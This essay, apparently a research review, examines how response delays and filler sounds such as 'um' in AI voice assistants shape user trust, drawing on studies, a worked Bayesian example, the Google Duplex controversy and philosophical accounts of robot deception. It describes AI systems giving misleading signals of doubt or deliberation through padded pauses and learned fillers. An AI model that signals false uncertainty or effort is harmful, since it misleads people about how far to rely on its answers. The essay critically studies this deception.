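The result was different for a task that people may consider less suited to machines. Sixty participants watched a person and an algorithm name the emotion on a series of faces. Quick choices again looked more confident, but confidence ratings for the person and the algorithm did not differ significantly overall. People who watched the algorithm first rated the person as more confident (73.2 compared with 68.9), while people who watched the person first rated the algorithm as more confident (71.0 compared with 67.4). Colombatto and Fleming suggest that watching humans make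 mistakes raised people's opinion of the algorithm. But both groups gave higher ratings to the agent they watched second, and ratings also tended to rise during the task, so the order of viewing may explain much of the pattern.

Colombatto and Fleming also tested whether people take more advice from a machine than from a person. Fifty-two participants chose between the grainy images, saw what another person or an algorithm had chosen, and could then change their minds. They switched more often when the algorithm disagreed with them than when the person did. This fits the idea that people defer to advisers who seem confident, but participants were not asked how confident each adviser seemed. They also did not see how long the adviser had taken, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether a delay makes people less likely to follow a machine's advice.

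### How the results can fit together

The table compares the main results for machines.

| Experiments | How people learned of the delay | What they judged | Effect of a longer delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efendić and colleagues | Read a description or a number | Accuracy of forecasts | Usually less accurate |
| Tan and colleagues | Waited for each reply | Thoughtfulness, usefulness and trust | More thoughtful; more useful at 9 seconds than at 2; no significant effect on trust |
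| Colombatto and Fleming | Watched a choice being made | Confidence | Less confident |

These results don't conflict, because confidence, effort and accuracy are different things. A doctor who studies a scan for a minute may seem less sure but more careful than one who glances at it. Whether a patient thinks the slower doctor is more likely to be right depends on whether the patient thinks such a scan needs a minute's study.

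People may judge machines the same way. A delay makes a machine seem less confident, but also as if it has worked harder. The extra work makes the answer seem better only if people think the task is hard for the machine. Forecasting sales seems easy for an algorithm, so slowness looks like a fault. Advising a friend about a career may seem hard for a chatbot, so a nine-second wait looks reasonable. Looking up a platform is probably closer to forecasting sales, in which case the traveller's assistant gains nothing from a long silence.

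This is an interpretation, because none of the three groups measured all of these judgements in the same people. Tan and colleagues did not ask how hard participants thought the tasks were for the chatbot. Other explanations are possible. Most participants in the forecasting studies could compare quick predictions with slow ones, whereas each chatbot user saw only one length of delay. Expectations may also have changed since 2020. Tan and colleagues point out that users can now often choose between a quick model and a slower one that reasons for longer to be more accurate, which may have taught some of them to associate waiting with quality.

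A supplementary study by Efendić and colleagues gives the interpretation some support. When they described the forecaster as having only average expertise, people judged slow predictions more accurate whether they came from a human or an algorithm. Forecasting might be hard for a mediocre algorithm.

Lavnikevich (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception*, describes another experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) on travel recommendations from ChatGPT. When the reply listed 4 destinations, people preferred to receive it after 2 seconds rather than 8. When the reply was more complex, listing 30 destinations, they showed no preference for either delay.

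Lavnikevich's master's thesis tested the idea more directly. Participants read or heard answers to simple and complex questions after a delay of 0.4 or 6 seconds and decided whether to believe them. She expected people to believe quick answers to simple questions and slow answers to complex ones. The results of the text experiment, with 36 people, leaned in that direction. In the voice experiment, 34 people tended to believe quick answers more often overall. The predicted pattern was not statistically significant in either experiment, though both were small enough to miss a modest effect.

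### Silence on a telephone line

None of the three main sets of experiments used speech, and people are much less patient in conversation than in text chat. According to research that Lavnikevich reviews, speakers in many languages typically start their turn 0.2 to 0.3 seconds after the other person finishes. A reply that takes 0.7 seconds or more is more likely to be unwelcome, such as a refusal, than welcome. Researchers have defined a long gap in conversation as more than two seconds, and two seconds was the shortest wait in the chatbot experiment. A caller who hears nothing for nine seconds may well ask whether anyone is still there.

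The evidence from speech mostly links silence with doubt. In the experiments described earlier, listeners took a long silence before an answer as a sign of doubt, whether the speaker was a person or the fruit-naming robot. Matzinger and colleagues (2023), whose work Lavnikevich summarizes, found that longer pauses made speakers seem less knowledgeable and less confident. Listeners sometimes made allowances for non-native speakers, whose pauses they could attribute to the effort of using another language.

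These researchers did not ask how hard the speaker or robot seemed to have worked, so the traveller might hear both doubt and effort in the assistant's silence. His response is harder to predict, particularly if the assistant fills the silence with a phrase such as "Let me check."

### When a longer wait means something

A delay is real when the system needs the time to produce its answer. If a model reasons longer about some questions than others, as PolyAI says its telephone model does, a long silence can be evidence of more computation. The traveller would then be right that the assistant had, in a sense, thought harder, but its answer would not necessarily be more reliable than a quick one.

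Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions. It answers the 80 easy ones immediately and gets 76 right (95%). It spends eight seconds on each of the 20 hard ones and gets 15 right (75%). Had it answered the hard ones immediately, it would have got only 8 right (40%). The extra computation made its answers to the hard questions more accurate, but they were still well below the accuracy of its answers to the easy ones. A listener who trusts the slow answers more than the quick ones because the assistant spent longer on them is therefore making a mistake.

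The relationship could also be the reverse, as with the imaginary assistant described earlier, which made fewer errors on the questions it passed to a stronger model. Only measurement can show which is true of a particular assistant.

A fixed delay can't help a listener decide which answers to check, because it is the same for every answer. Some of the people who waited nine seconds for every reply from Tan's chatbot may still have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought.

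Padding (deliberately delaying a reply that is ready) can also remove information that a real delay would have provided. If an assistant needs one second for easy questions and up to eight for hard ones, holding every reply until eight seconds have passed would make the wait the same for both. Adding three seconds to every reply would be less damaging, because hard questions would still take longer and a regular user could learn the difference. But a new user would not know the assistant's usual speed and might think every answer had been difficult. Random delays would make the pattern harder for anyone to learn.

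Designers can also make a delay vary with something other than difficulty. Lavnikevich describes a customer-service chatbot, tested by Gnewuch and colleagues (2018), whose delay was calculated from the number of words and syllables in a message. People found it more human-like and more satisfying than a version that replied almost instantly. But its delays reflected how complicated the wording was, so they would help a customer spot wrong answers only if complicated wording went with more errors.

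Padded and real delays sound the same to a listener. The traveller could learn a little by asking the assistant some very easy questions. If it takes as long to add two and two as to find his platform, the length of its silence probably doesn't indicate how hard the question was.

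## How does uninformative hesitation distort trust in individual answers?

A traveller who can't tell whether an assistant's hesitation means anything may interpret it as he would a human clerk's. He will then trust some answers too little and others too much, even if he knows how often the assistant is right overall.

### A clerk and a machine

The numbers in this example are invented. A clerk answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. She hesitates before 20% of her right answers and 60% of her wrong ones. That makes 160 hesitant answers that are right and 120 that are wrong, so a listener who hears her hesitate should put the chance that she is right at 160 out of 280, or 57%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

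P(right | hesitation) = P(hesitation | right) × P(right) ÷ P(hesitation) = 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 0.57

When she answers fluently, she is right 640 times out of 720, or 89%.

A voice assistant answers 1,000 questions and also gets 800 right. It hesitates before 28% of its answers, as often as the clerk does, but at random.

| Speaker and manner | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk, hesitant | 160 | 120 | 57% |
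| Clerk, fluent | 640 | 80 | 89% |
| Assistant, hesitant | 224 | 56 | 80% |
| Assistant, fluent | 576 | 144 | 80% |

The traveller, who learned about hesitation from clerks, gives the assistant's hesitant answers a 57% chance of being right and its fluent ones 89%. Both kinds are right 80% of the time, so his confidence is 23 points too low for hesitant answers and 9 points too high for fluent ones. Because fluent answers are more common, the errors cancel out and his average confidence is also 80%. If a survey asked him how often the assistant is right, he could answer accurately, and the company would have no sign that he misjudges every answer.

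Forecasters often score probabilities by the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. If the traveller ignored hesitation and gave every answer an 80% chance of being right, he would score 0.16 with either speaker. Using hesitation improves his score to 0.14 with the clerk and worsens it to 0.18 with the assistant. If he asks both the same number of questions, his overall score is still 0.16.

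Real clerks' hesitation probably reveals less than this clerk's does. In the Turkish quiz, disfluency had no clear link to wrong answers, and people in the Dutch quiz who said "uh" were usually still fairly sure. But the traveller's mistake about the assistant depends on how much he believes a clerk's "um" reveals, not on how much it actually does. If he overestimates this, he will misjudge the assistant by more.

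### What the mistake costs

The traveller checks the departures board, which is always right, only when the speaker hesitates. He checks 280 answers from each speaker. He catches 120 of the clerk's 200 errors (60%) but only 56 of the assistant's (28%). He would catch as many of the assistant's errors, on average, by checking 280 of its answers at random. To catch 60% of its errors, he would have to check about 600 answers.

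If a trip to the board takes him 3 minutes and going to the wrong platform wastes 20, he should check whenever the chance of error is above 3/20, or 15%. The assistant is wrong 20% of the time however it sounds, so he should check every answer, which would take 3,000 minutes. Instead, he skips the fluent answers because he thinks only 11% of them are wrong. His 280 checks and the 144 errors he misses take 3,720 minutes in total.

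If going to the wrong platform delays him by only 10 minutes, checking an answer is worthwhile only when the chance that it's wrong is above 30%. He should check nothing and lose 2,000 minutes to errors. But he thinks 43% of the hesitant answers are wrong, so he checks those and loses 2,280 minutes in all. The assistant's "um" does harm when he uses it to decide which answers to check, but makes no difference when the stakes are so high that he checks everything or so low that he checks nothing.

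People also check less carefully than this traveller. In the first of two experiments in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 Americans planned four events. They could request advice written by ChatGPT, from which the researchers had removed a key step. The researchers warned them that such systems make mistakes and offered a bonus for the most complete plans. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. If an "um" prompts only a quick glance at the answer, people will catch even fewer errors than the example suggests.

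### Always hesitating, never hesitating

An assistant's "um" would also be uninformative if it came before every answer. The traveller would give each answer a 57% chance of being right and check all 1,000. He would catch every error, but he would have no special reason to doubt most of the answers he checked. If the assistant never hesitated, he would give each answer an 89% chance, check none of them and miss all 200 errors.

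Fluency can therefore mislead too. When a clerk answers without hesitating, the traveller has some evidence that she knows the answer. He takes an assistant's fluency as the same evidence, even when the assistant is incapable of hesitating. A designer who removes every "um" prevents unjustified doubt, but the traveller may still place unjustified confidence in the assistant's answers.

With these two assistants, the traveller's average confidence is also wrong. It is correct only if the assistant hesitates on 28% of answers, as the clerk does. A company that matched the human rate would make the voice more realistic and also make the traveller's errors harder to detect from his overall opinion of it.

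A listener might stop doubting a voice that hesitates constantly. After enough answers, he might come to hear the "um" as a habit, as players in the 30-round game run by Jacka and colleagues may have done.

### Partial doubt

So far the traveller has been certain that the assistant's hesitations work like a clerk's. If he is less certain, his errors shrink in proportion. Let *w* be the probability he gives to the hesitations being like a clerk's, with the remaining probability on their being random. His confidence is then:

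- after a hesitation, 80% − (23 points × *w*)
- after a fluent answer, 80% + (9 points × *w*)

| *w* | Confidence in a hesitant answer | Confidence in a fluent answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57% | 89% |
| 50% | 69% | 84% |
| 25% | 74% | 82% |
| 0% | 80% | 80% |

This simple rule holds because the traveller expects the same number of hesitations from either kind of voice, so he can't tell from one hesitation which kind he is hearing. If he expected a decorative voice to hesitate twice as often as a clerk, each "um" would be evidence that the voice was decorative. If he started out 50% confident that the voice hesitated as a clerk would, one "um" would lower that to 33%, and he would give the answer a 72% chance of being right instead of 69%.

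His behaviour may not improve as smoothly as his beliefs. At 50%, he thinks 31% of hesitant answers are wrong, so if he checks whenever the chance of error is above 30%, he will make just as many needless trips to the board as before. But if his threshold is 15%, the same doubt corrects his behaviour, because he now thinks 16% of fluent answers are wrong and so checks everything.

### What people do with a hesitant answer

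*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice about what to do. Whether real listeners behave like the traveller is a question about reliance. The paper points out that records of conversations with AI systems don't show most of users' later decisions. A log might show that the traveller thanked the assistant, but not that he then walked to the board.

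An ideal experiment would have a voice give right and wrong answers, each with and without hesitation, and record which answers people acted on. No published experiment appears to have done this. The football prediction study described earlier comes close, since participants earned real money from their choices, but they read response times on a screen rather than hearing a voice hesitate.

*Calling um... john or calling john!* (Aharonson, Aharonson and colleagues, 2012) tested a simulated Hebrew voice-dialling system that misheard 8 of 20 names. One version always sounded confident. A second hesitated more when its confidence in the name was lower, drawing out the word for "to" and sometimes adding "um". A third hesitated when it was right and sounded confident when it was wrong. Twenty-two people each tried two of the versions and rated them from 1 to 7.

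The version that hesitated when unsure scored highest for credibility, averaging 4.83. Some users said its hesitations warned them of errors, and others liked having more time to stop a wrong call. The reversed version frustrated people most, and some called it confused or weird. Yet it scored 4.54 for credibility, compared with 3.92 for the version that never hesitated. Hesitation may have made the system sound more credible even when it was misleading, but Aharonson and colleagues ran no significance tests and call their results preliminary. They also collected only ratings, so they can't show whether anyone acted on the hesitations. None of the versions hesitated at random, so a user who worked out that the reversed version was reversed could have used its hesitations as a reliable guide.

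The closest spoken evidence on behaviour comes from a study of a robot tutor. In *Sense and Sensibility*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025) had 40 Swedish high-school students discuss eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits with the robot. On four of them, the robot was right and the researchers varied how certain it seemed. When it seemed uncertain, it spoke more slowly, used filled and silent pauses, half closed its eyes and said things like "I might be wrong". Students sided with it 94.4% of the time when it seemed certain, 82.6% when it was neutral and 71.4% when it seemed uncertain.

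Since the robot was right on all four statements, every student who rejected its answer got the question wrong. The uncertain manner therefore caused the kind of under-trust in the example, but the effect can't be attributed to the pauses alone, because they came with doubtful words and a doubtful face. The experiment also can't measure over-trust caused by sounding certain, because the robot always argued in a neutral manner for the two other statements, on which it was wrong.

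Other research suggests that the sound of a voice alone may have a smaller effect. In *Voicing Uncertainty*, Stokes, Sanker and Cogley (2024) presented uncertain data to people in speech, text and charts. Presenting it mainly in speech led people to make more risky decisions, but did not make them trust the forecasts more. A higher-pitched voice made people slightly more confident in their decisions, but other characteristics of the voice had little effect on their decisions or their trust in the forecast. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans asked an imitation chatbot preset questions. Those who heard a synthetic voice as well as reading the text rated the same answers as more accurate, but overall were no more or less likely to say they would check them elsewhere. Neither experiment tested "um". In both, changes in people's ratings did not match changes in their decisions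 or plans, so ratings alone are weak evidence of reliance.

### Evidence from written confidence

Researchers have studied reliance more closely with written answers than with spoken ones. In a 2024 experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Spoken doubt might also change what people do, although listeners have to infer doubt from an "um", whereas a written hedge states it outright.

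*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on misplaced confidence. In the study, 184 people attempted 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering each one, they saw a simulated AI's suggestion, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on 10 of the puzzles. The confidence label matched the AI's accuracy on 8 puzzles (high when it was right or low when it was wrong), was reversed on 7, and was medium on the other 5.

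The AI's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the confidence label matched whether the suggestion was right, but by only 2 when the label was reversed. People accepted more wrong suggestions when the confidence was high and rejected more right ones when it was low. Fregosi and colleagues measured the second error among people who had started with a wrong answer, comparing how often they rejected a right suggestion with how often they accepted it. The measure was 0.53 when the suggestion had high confidence and 5.96 when it had low confidence.

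Although these labels were often reversed rather than random, each person saw a mixture of accurate and reversed ones. Of the 15 puzzles labelled high or low, the label was accurate for 8 and misleading for 7, so over the whole session it was barely more reliable than a coin toss, yet people still followed it. The traveller is in much the same position, because a random "um" will sometimes come before an error and sometimes before a correct answer.

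All participants saw the puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the difference in the results could come from the puzzles themselves. Fregosi and colleagues also cite Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), who found that making an AI seem more confident than it should be can sometimes help people make better decisions. That could happen if people generally undervalue good advice. The finding does not support random hesitation, which lowers confidence in good and bad answers alike.

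Even accurate information about uncertainty does not fully protect people from wrong answers. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared four ways of presenting an AI model's uncertainty. One of them, a calibrated frequency, helped people adjust their reliance to that uncertainty, but people still switched to wrong suggestions under all four. A listener might therefore catch fewer than 60% of errors even if an assistant hesitated exactly as the clerk does.

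### Would listeners learn to ignore it?

The traveller could learn that the assistant's "um" means nothing by tracking which answers turn out to be right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people learn from an assistant's record in text conversations. Students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four discussions, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

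In the first experiment, students saw the correct answer after each discussion. A chatbot that had been right in the first four discussions persuaded 95% of them in the fifth, and one that had been wrong in all four still persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, students never saw the correct answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%, so the earlier wrong answers did not noticeably reduce the chatbot's influence.

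The chatbot's influence probably explains only part of the 61%, because the fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have changed their answer by chance. In a third experiment, with 420 students, the last question was the one each student had been most confidently right about, and the chatbot argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, the chatbot with a perfect record persuaded 67% and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. Feedback therefore greatly reduced the influence of the chatbot that had always been wrong, but may not have removed it.

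Some students in the third experiment received only a one-line hint stating an answer. Such a hint is closer to an "um", since neither gives reasons. With feedback, hints with a good record persuaded 25% and hints with a bad record persuaded 6%. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People can apparently learn how much to trust a bare cue if they find out which answers were right.

The traveller has a harder task than the students in Jones and colleagues' study, who had to notice how often an adviser was right. He has to notice that answers with and without an "um" are right equally often. If he reasoned perfectly and started with even odds that the "ums" followed the clerk's pattern or were random, he would need to learn the outcomes of about 50 answers on average before the odds reached 20 to 1 in favour of random. If he expected clerks to reveal only half as much, he would need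 roughly four times as many. Meanwhile, a fifth of the assistant's "ums" would come before wrong answers, and each would seem to confirm what he already believed.

He will also rarely get such complete feedback. With platforms he finds out quickly, because he can see whether the train is there. But Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask AI systems about things they don't know, which makes it hard for them to notice errors. The outcome of financial or career advice may come late and have many causes, and some questions about history or personal relationships never get a definite answer.

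Checking only the hesitant answers can increase the traveller's misplaced trust in the fluent ones. He expects 57% of the hesitant answers to be right and finds that 80% are. He could conclude that the hesitations mean nothing, but if he is sure that they work like a clerk's, he will conclude that the assistant is better than he thought. By Bayes' rule, a speaker with the clerk's pattern whose hesitant answers are right 80% of the time must be right 92% of the time overall and 96% of the time when fluent. The traveller would then expect 96% of the fluent answers to be right, up from 89%, although only 80% are. To discover his mistake, he has to check some fluent answers too.

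Telling users that the hesitation is uninformative might work faster, since listeners stopped drawing the usual inference from a human speaker's "uh" when they knew she had trouble recognizing objects. But knowing about a problem does not always change behaviour. In Jones's second experiment, students rated the chatbot that was always wrong as incorrect more often than the one that was always right, yet both chatbots persuaded the same number of students. A company could test a notice about the hesitation by recording whether users who read it still check the answers that follow an "um".

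### Could the habit spread to human speakers?

Someone who learns to ignore an assistant's "um" might begin to ignore a clerk's too. This is conjecture, since none of these experiments tested it. If so, the traveller would lose a useful cue and have to check the clerk's answers at random. By checking 280 of them, he would catch about 56 errors instead of 120.

Listeners may be able to keep one rule for clerks and another for software, since in Barr and Seyfeddinipur's experiment they interpreted an "um" according to what was new for the person speaking. But they would need to know which they were listening to. If half the voices on a telephone enquiry line were synthetic and the traveller couldn't tell them apart, 69% of the hesitant answers he heard would be right. He would be correct to give each one a 69% chance of being right, but he would then trust a hesitant clerk 12 percentage points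 too much. This error wouldn't require a bad habit, because the synthetic voices would have made hesitation less informative for everyone who called the line.

Researchers could test for a lasting effect by having two groups use an assistant for several weeks. The assistant would hesitate at random for one group and mostly before errors for the other. Both groups would then hear recordings of people answering quiz questions and decide which answers to check. If the first group paid less attention to the speakers' hesitations than the second, their habit of ignoring the assistant's hesitations would have carried over to people.

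## Is it deceptive to make a machine hesitate?

An "um" added for effect can lead a listener to doubt an answer that is as reliable as any other. Whether the company behind the voice has deceived the listener depends partly on what the listener wrongly believes. They may think a person is speaking, or they may know it is a machine but think it is unsure or still working on the answer. In 2018, Google demonstrated a telephone assistant that said "um", and critics mostly objected that people would mistake it for a human caller. Google promised that the assistant would identify itself, which corrects that mistake but does not explain what its pauses mean.

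### Google Duplex

At Google's developer conference on 8 May 2018, chief executive Sundar Pichai played recordings of Duplex, an automated assistant, calling a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings. Duplex said "um" and "hmm", and the people who answered apparently did not know they were talking to software. According to Bloomberg's *Google grapples with 'horrifying' reaction to Duplex AI experiment* (2018), the audience cheered.

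In *Google Duplex*, Google's announcement of the system, Leviathan and Matias (2018) explain that Duplex built part of its speech by joining recorded pieces, and added a "hmm" or "uh" where it joined very different sounds. It also added them during what they call "synthetic waits", to signal that it was still processing. In Google's user studies, conversations with these sounds seemed more familiar and natural.

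Duplex also adjusted its timing. People expect an instant reply to a simple "hello?", so Duplex switched to faster but less reliable models. In extreme cases it did not wait for its main neural network and usually sounded more hesitant, as a person might after only half understanding a question. In other situations, such as after a very complex sentence, Google added a delay because it made the conversation feel more natural.

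A receptionist could therefore hear an "uh" that hid a join in the audio, an "uh" that accompanied a rough guess at what she had said, and a pause that the software did not need. Only the second had an obvious link to error, and the announcement gives no figures on how strong that link was. She had no way to tell it from the others.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying". She objected that Google had not disclosed that the caller was a bot and had added "ummm" and "aaah" "to deceive the human on the other end" (Fortune, 2018). Thomas King of the Oxford Internet Institute said Google's experiments appeared "designed to deceive" (The Canary, 2018). He said the experiments mainly tested whether people could distinguish the assistant from a real person, and he did not see why Google had not studied the user's experience instead.

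Google had not decided how to respond. The day after the demonstration, Scott Huffman, an executive on the Google Assistant team, suggested to Bloomberg that Duplex could introduce itself as the Google Assistant calling for a client. He rejected an obviously robotic voice because people would "probably hang up". Ryan Germick, a designer who worked on the assistant, told developers the same day, "We don't want to pretend to be a human." Google then promised "disclosure built-in" and a system that was "appropriately identified", in a statement quoted in The Irish News' *Google’s AI phone calling software will not pretend to be human* (2018). BuzzFeed News' *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls* noted that the company did not explain how the disclosure would work.

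In late June, Google let reporters answer Duplex's calls. Nakashima (2018), in *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout*, describes a call in which Duplex introduced itself as "Google's automated booking service", warned that it would record the call, and then asked, "Um, can I book a table for Saturday, the 30th?" Google had kept the "um" even though the listener now knew that the caller was a machine.

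Huffman told the reporters that Google was not trying to trick people. He said people had hung up on an early, robotic-sounding prototype, and that the success rate rose each time the team made the voice more natural. By June, Duplex was completing four out of five calls without human help. The team changed the whole voice, though, so these results don't show how much the "ums" contributed. They also don't show why people stayed on the line. Some may have stayed because they thought they were talking to a person.

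Gruber (2018), a technology writer, thought the fillers worked exactly that way and called Google's denial disingenuous. He asked why, if "ums" were good for conversation, the ordinary Google Assistant didn't say them to its own users, who knew it was a machine. But he doubted the trick did any harm, because a restaurant gets the same booking in about the same time whether a person or a machine makes the call.

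Huffman also defended the fillers as politeness. In an example from Engadget (2018), a restaurant reads back the wrong number of diners and Duplex replies, "Um, actually, it's for five", which sounds gentler than a flat "no". That "um" suggests reluctance to contradict someone, not doubt about the number. The Engadget reporter, who knew from the start of her call that she was talking to a machine, found the human voice distracting and wondered why it had to keep up the pretence.

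### What kind of deception?

Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, starts by roughly defining robot deception as giving a signal that creates a false or misleading impression. Many philosophers also require that someone meant to mislead. Google's engineers chose to add "uh" to Duplex's synthetic waits, but the speech model Bark picked up its "ums" from recordings without anyone choosing them. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that deception needs no intention, because a false belief can arise without one, and that it is wrong when it harms individuals or society. On their view, even a learned "um" can deceive the traveller, and it is wrong because of the harm from needless trips to the board and missed errors.

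Danaher also summarizes an account by Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell (2017), in which a speaker deceives by breaking the norms of a conversation to serve some other purpose. With a machine, that purpose may be the designer's. If people say "um" to announce a delay, as Clark and Fox Tree argue, a machine that says it with the answer ready breaks a norm, and the other purpose may be a company's wish to keep people on the line. A learned "um" has no such purpose at first, but it acquires one if the company discovers that the sound misleads people and keeps it because they like the voice.

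Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception. A robot can deceive people about the outside world, suggest an internal state or capacity that it lacks, or hide one that it has. Suppose the assistant says "Um, platform four" and the train is at platform four. The traveller has been given the correct platform, but the "um" suggests a doubt that the machine did not have. This is an example of the second kind, which Danaher calls superficial state deception.

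Synthetic hesitation does not fit neatly into one kind of deception. If software holds back a finished answer for four seconds, the silence suggests work that is not happening and hides the fact that the answer is ready. Danaher considers hiding a state the most serious kind of deception and compares it to betrayal. An assistant whose answers to the same question keep changing may also hide that inconsistency by always sounding fluent, though it is debatable whether ordinary fluency counts as a signal at all.

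Danaher argues that it is mostly not deception for a robot to suggest an inner state it lacks. His theory, which he calls ethical behaviourism, holds that people should judge a robot's inner states by its behaviour, as they judge each other's. He is replying to critics such as Sherry Turkle, who wrote that "simulated feeling is never feeling". The theory is a stronger defence of a robot that acts fond of its owner than of a decorative "um". Nobody can check the robot's affection except through its behaviour, but auditors can compare an assistant's "ums" with its errors. If it says "um" as often before answers it always gets right as before other answers, the rest of its behaviour contradicts the "um".

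Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel (2018) judge humanlike cues by how well they help people and machines coordinate. By that standard, a hesitation sound works well when it stops a caller from talking over the reply, but badly when the traveller uses it to decide whether to check the board.

*Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (Leong and Selinger, 2019) classifies types of "dishonest anthropomorphism", the use of humanlike features to mislead people about a machine. It builds on an earlier law review article that imagined a robot looking away from someone while a hidden camera kept recording. People relax when a robot looks away because a person who looks away can't see them. The traveller who hears "um" and goes to check the departures board is applying the same kind of human rule. The company gains nothing from that needless trip, whereas the robot's averted eyes let it watch someone who thinks he is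 unobserved. It has more to gain from a pause that makes a sales recommendation seem carefully considered.

### The case for the fillers

Critics complained that Duplex used fillers to make people think a person was calling. Defenders can now reply that many listeners know they are hearing a machine. ChatGPT's voice, for example, says "hmm" to people who have opened an app to talk to it, which makes Gruber's question somewhat less compelling than it was in 2018. The TechRadar writer who counted the voice's noises also heard sighs and what sounded like breaths, but she knew throughout that she was talking to ChatGPT, so the sounds can't be meant only to impersonate a person.

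Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares the illusions of speaking machines to stage magic. The comparison suits a user who enjoys a lifelike voice and knows it is artificial. It fits less well for a traveller who has no idea that a machine's pause might be a trick, because a magician's audience expects tricks.

If critics object that there is no thought behind a machine's "um", defenders can answer that the sound is still useful because it keeps the machine's turn and makes a wait easier to bear. OSNews describes how Duplex said "mmhmm" when someone asked it to wait, which showed that it was still on the line. In the virtual-reality experiment, most people preferred characters that filled the wait by acting out thinking. In Scientific American's *So, Umm, Google Duplex’s Chatter Is Not Quite Human*, the speech researcher Timo Baumann pointed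 out that an "umm" in one Duplex call gave the listener a little time to prepare for the information that followed. He thought Duplex was probably just putting fillers in reasonable places, but that the listener would benefit either way. This defence works if the listener takes the sound to mean "wait", but not for the traveller who takes it to mean "I may be wrong".

Eytan Adar, Desney Tan and Jaime Teevan defend some deception in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (2013). They argue that designers sometimes deceive users for the users' benefit as well as their own, and that researchers should study these cases instead of only trying to stamp deception out. One of their examples is a 1960s telephone switching system that put callers through to a wrong number when it failed to connect a call correctly. Callers assumed they had misdialled, hung up and tried again.

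A filler fits their description if it spares the user an unpleasant silence. But Duplex's user was the customer who wanted a table, while the person who heard the "um" was a restaurant worker. The defence therefore depends on Gruber's point that the restaurant loses nothing. Gruber also compares the fillers to films, which are still pictures that change quickly enough to look like movement. But filmgoers don't have to decide anything based on whether the pictures really move, whereas the traveller has to decide whether to check the board.

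A filler is easier to defend if it would still help people who knew why it was there. A caller who knows that "one moment" is an automatic phrase still learns that the line is open. A deliberate delay can also have a purpose that the company could disclose. Tan and colleagues cite research in which well-presented delays made people better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice and less likely to over-rely on it. A pause that makes advice seem carefully considered is harder to defend, because it would probably stop working if listeners knew that the machine was idle.

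### Real, copied and added hesitation

Suppose an assistant says "Let me check" while it searches the timetable for a traveller. The phrase is roughly true, and so is a "hmm" if the traveller takes it to mean there will be a wait. But the traveller may still think the assistant is unsure, even though the search could have made its answer more reliable. A designer can reduce that risk by having the assistant say what it is doing, such as "I'm looking at today's timetable", as long as that is true.

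A filler copied from training speech is harder to judge. Block says that Dessa learned from human conversation alone, so its engineers may never have decided that it should sound hesitant. If its pauses mislead people, this is closer to a product defect than a lie. What the company owes listeners then depends on what it knows. Before testing the model, it can truthfully say that it does not know what the pauses mean. If an audit finds that they are unrelated to the model's errors, the company is responsible for keeping them and for not disclosing the finding.

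A delay added to make a machine look thoughtful is the clearest case of deception. The designer knows the answer is ready, and the delay impresses listeners only because they think it isn't. Longer waits made a chatbot's replies seem more thoughtful, and Tan and colleagues call delay a design variable "with ethical implications".

The designer's reason for adding a pause and the decision the listener has to make both matter, though. Google said it wanted Duplex's pauses after complicated sentences to make the conversation more natural. A receptionist may have thought the software was working harder than it was, but she could book the table either way. If a bank adds the same pause before its assistant recommends a loan, the customer may accept advice she would otherwise have questioned.

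### What "this is an AI" leaves uncorrected

After Duplex began to identify itself, Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along* declared that there was no longer any concern about deceiving or manipulating the receptionist. The article also noted that Google had kept the "ums." Its conclusion is fair about who is calling, but the receptionist can't tell from the announcement what the "ums" mean.

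The traveller has the same problem. He doubts the assistant's hesitant answers because he expects it to hesitate for the same reasons a clerk would. Telling him that he is talking to an AI removes that doubt only if he also concludes that an AI hesitates for different reasons. He might instead reason that, since software doesn't get nervous, its "um" must reflect a calculation of how likely the answer is to be wrong.

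Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, also doubt that an announcement removes all deception. They place humanlike machines on levels from 0 to 3. A humanlike machine that reminds people "I am just a robot" is at level 1, which they recommend as the standard for most applications but still class as deception. They cite Marchegiani's argument that people can misapply human social norms to a chatbot even when they know what it is. However, their levels depend on how human a machine claims to be, not on whether a particular cue is accurate, so an assistant whose "um" reliably came before errors could be at the same level as one whose "um" was random.

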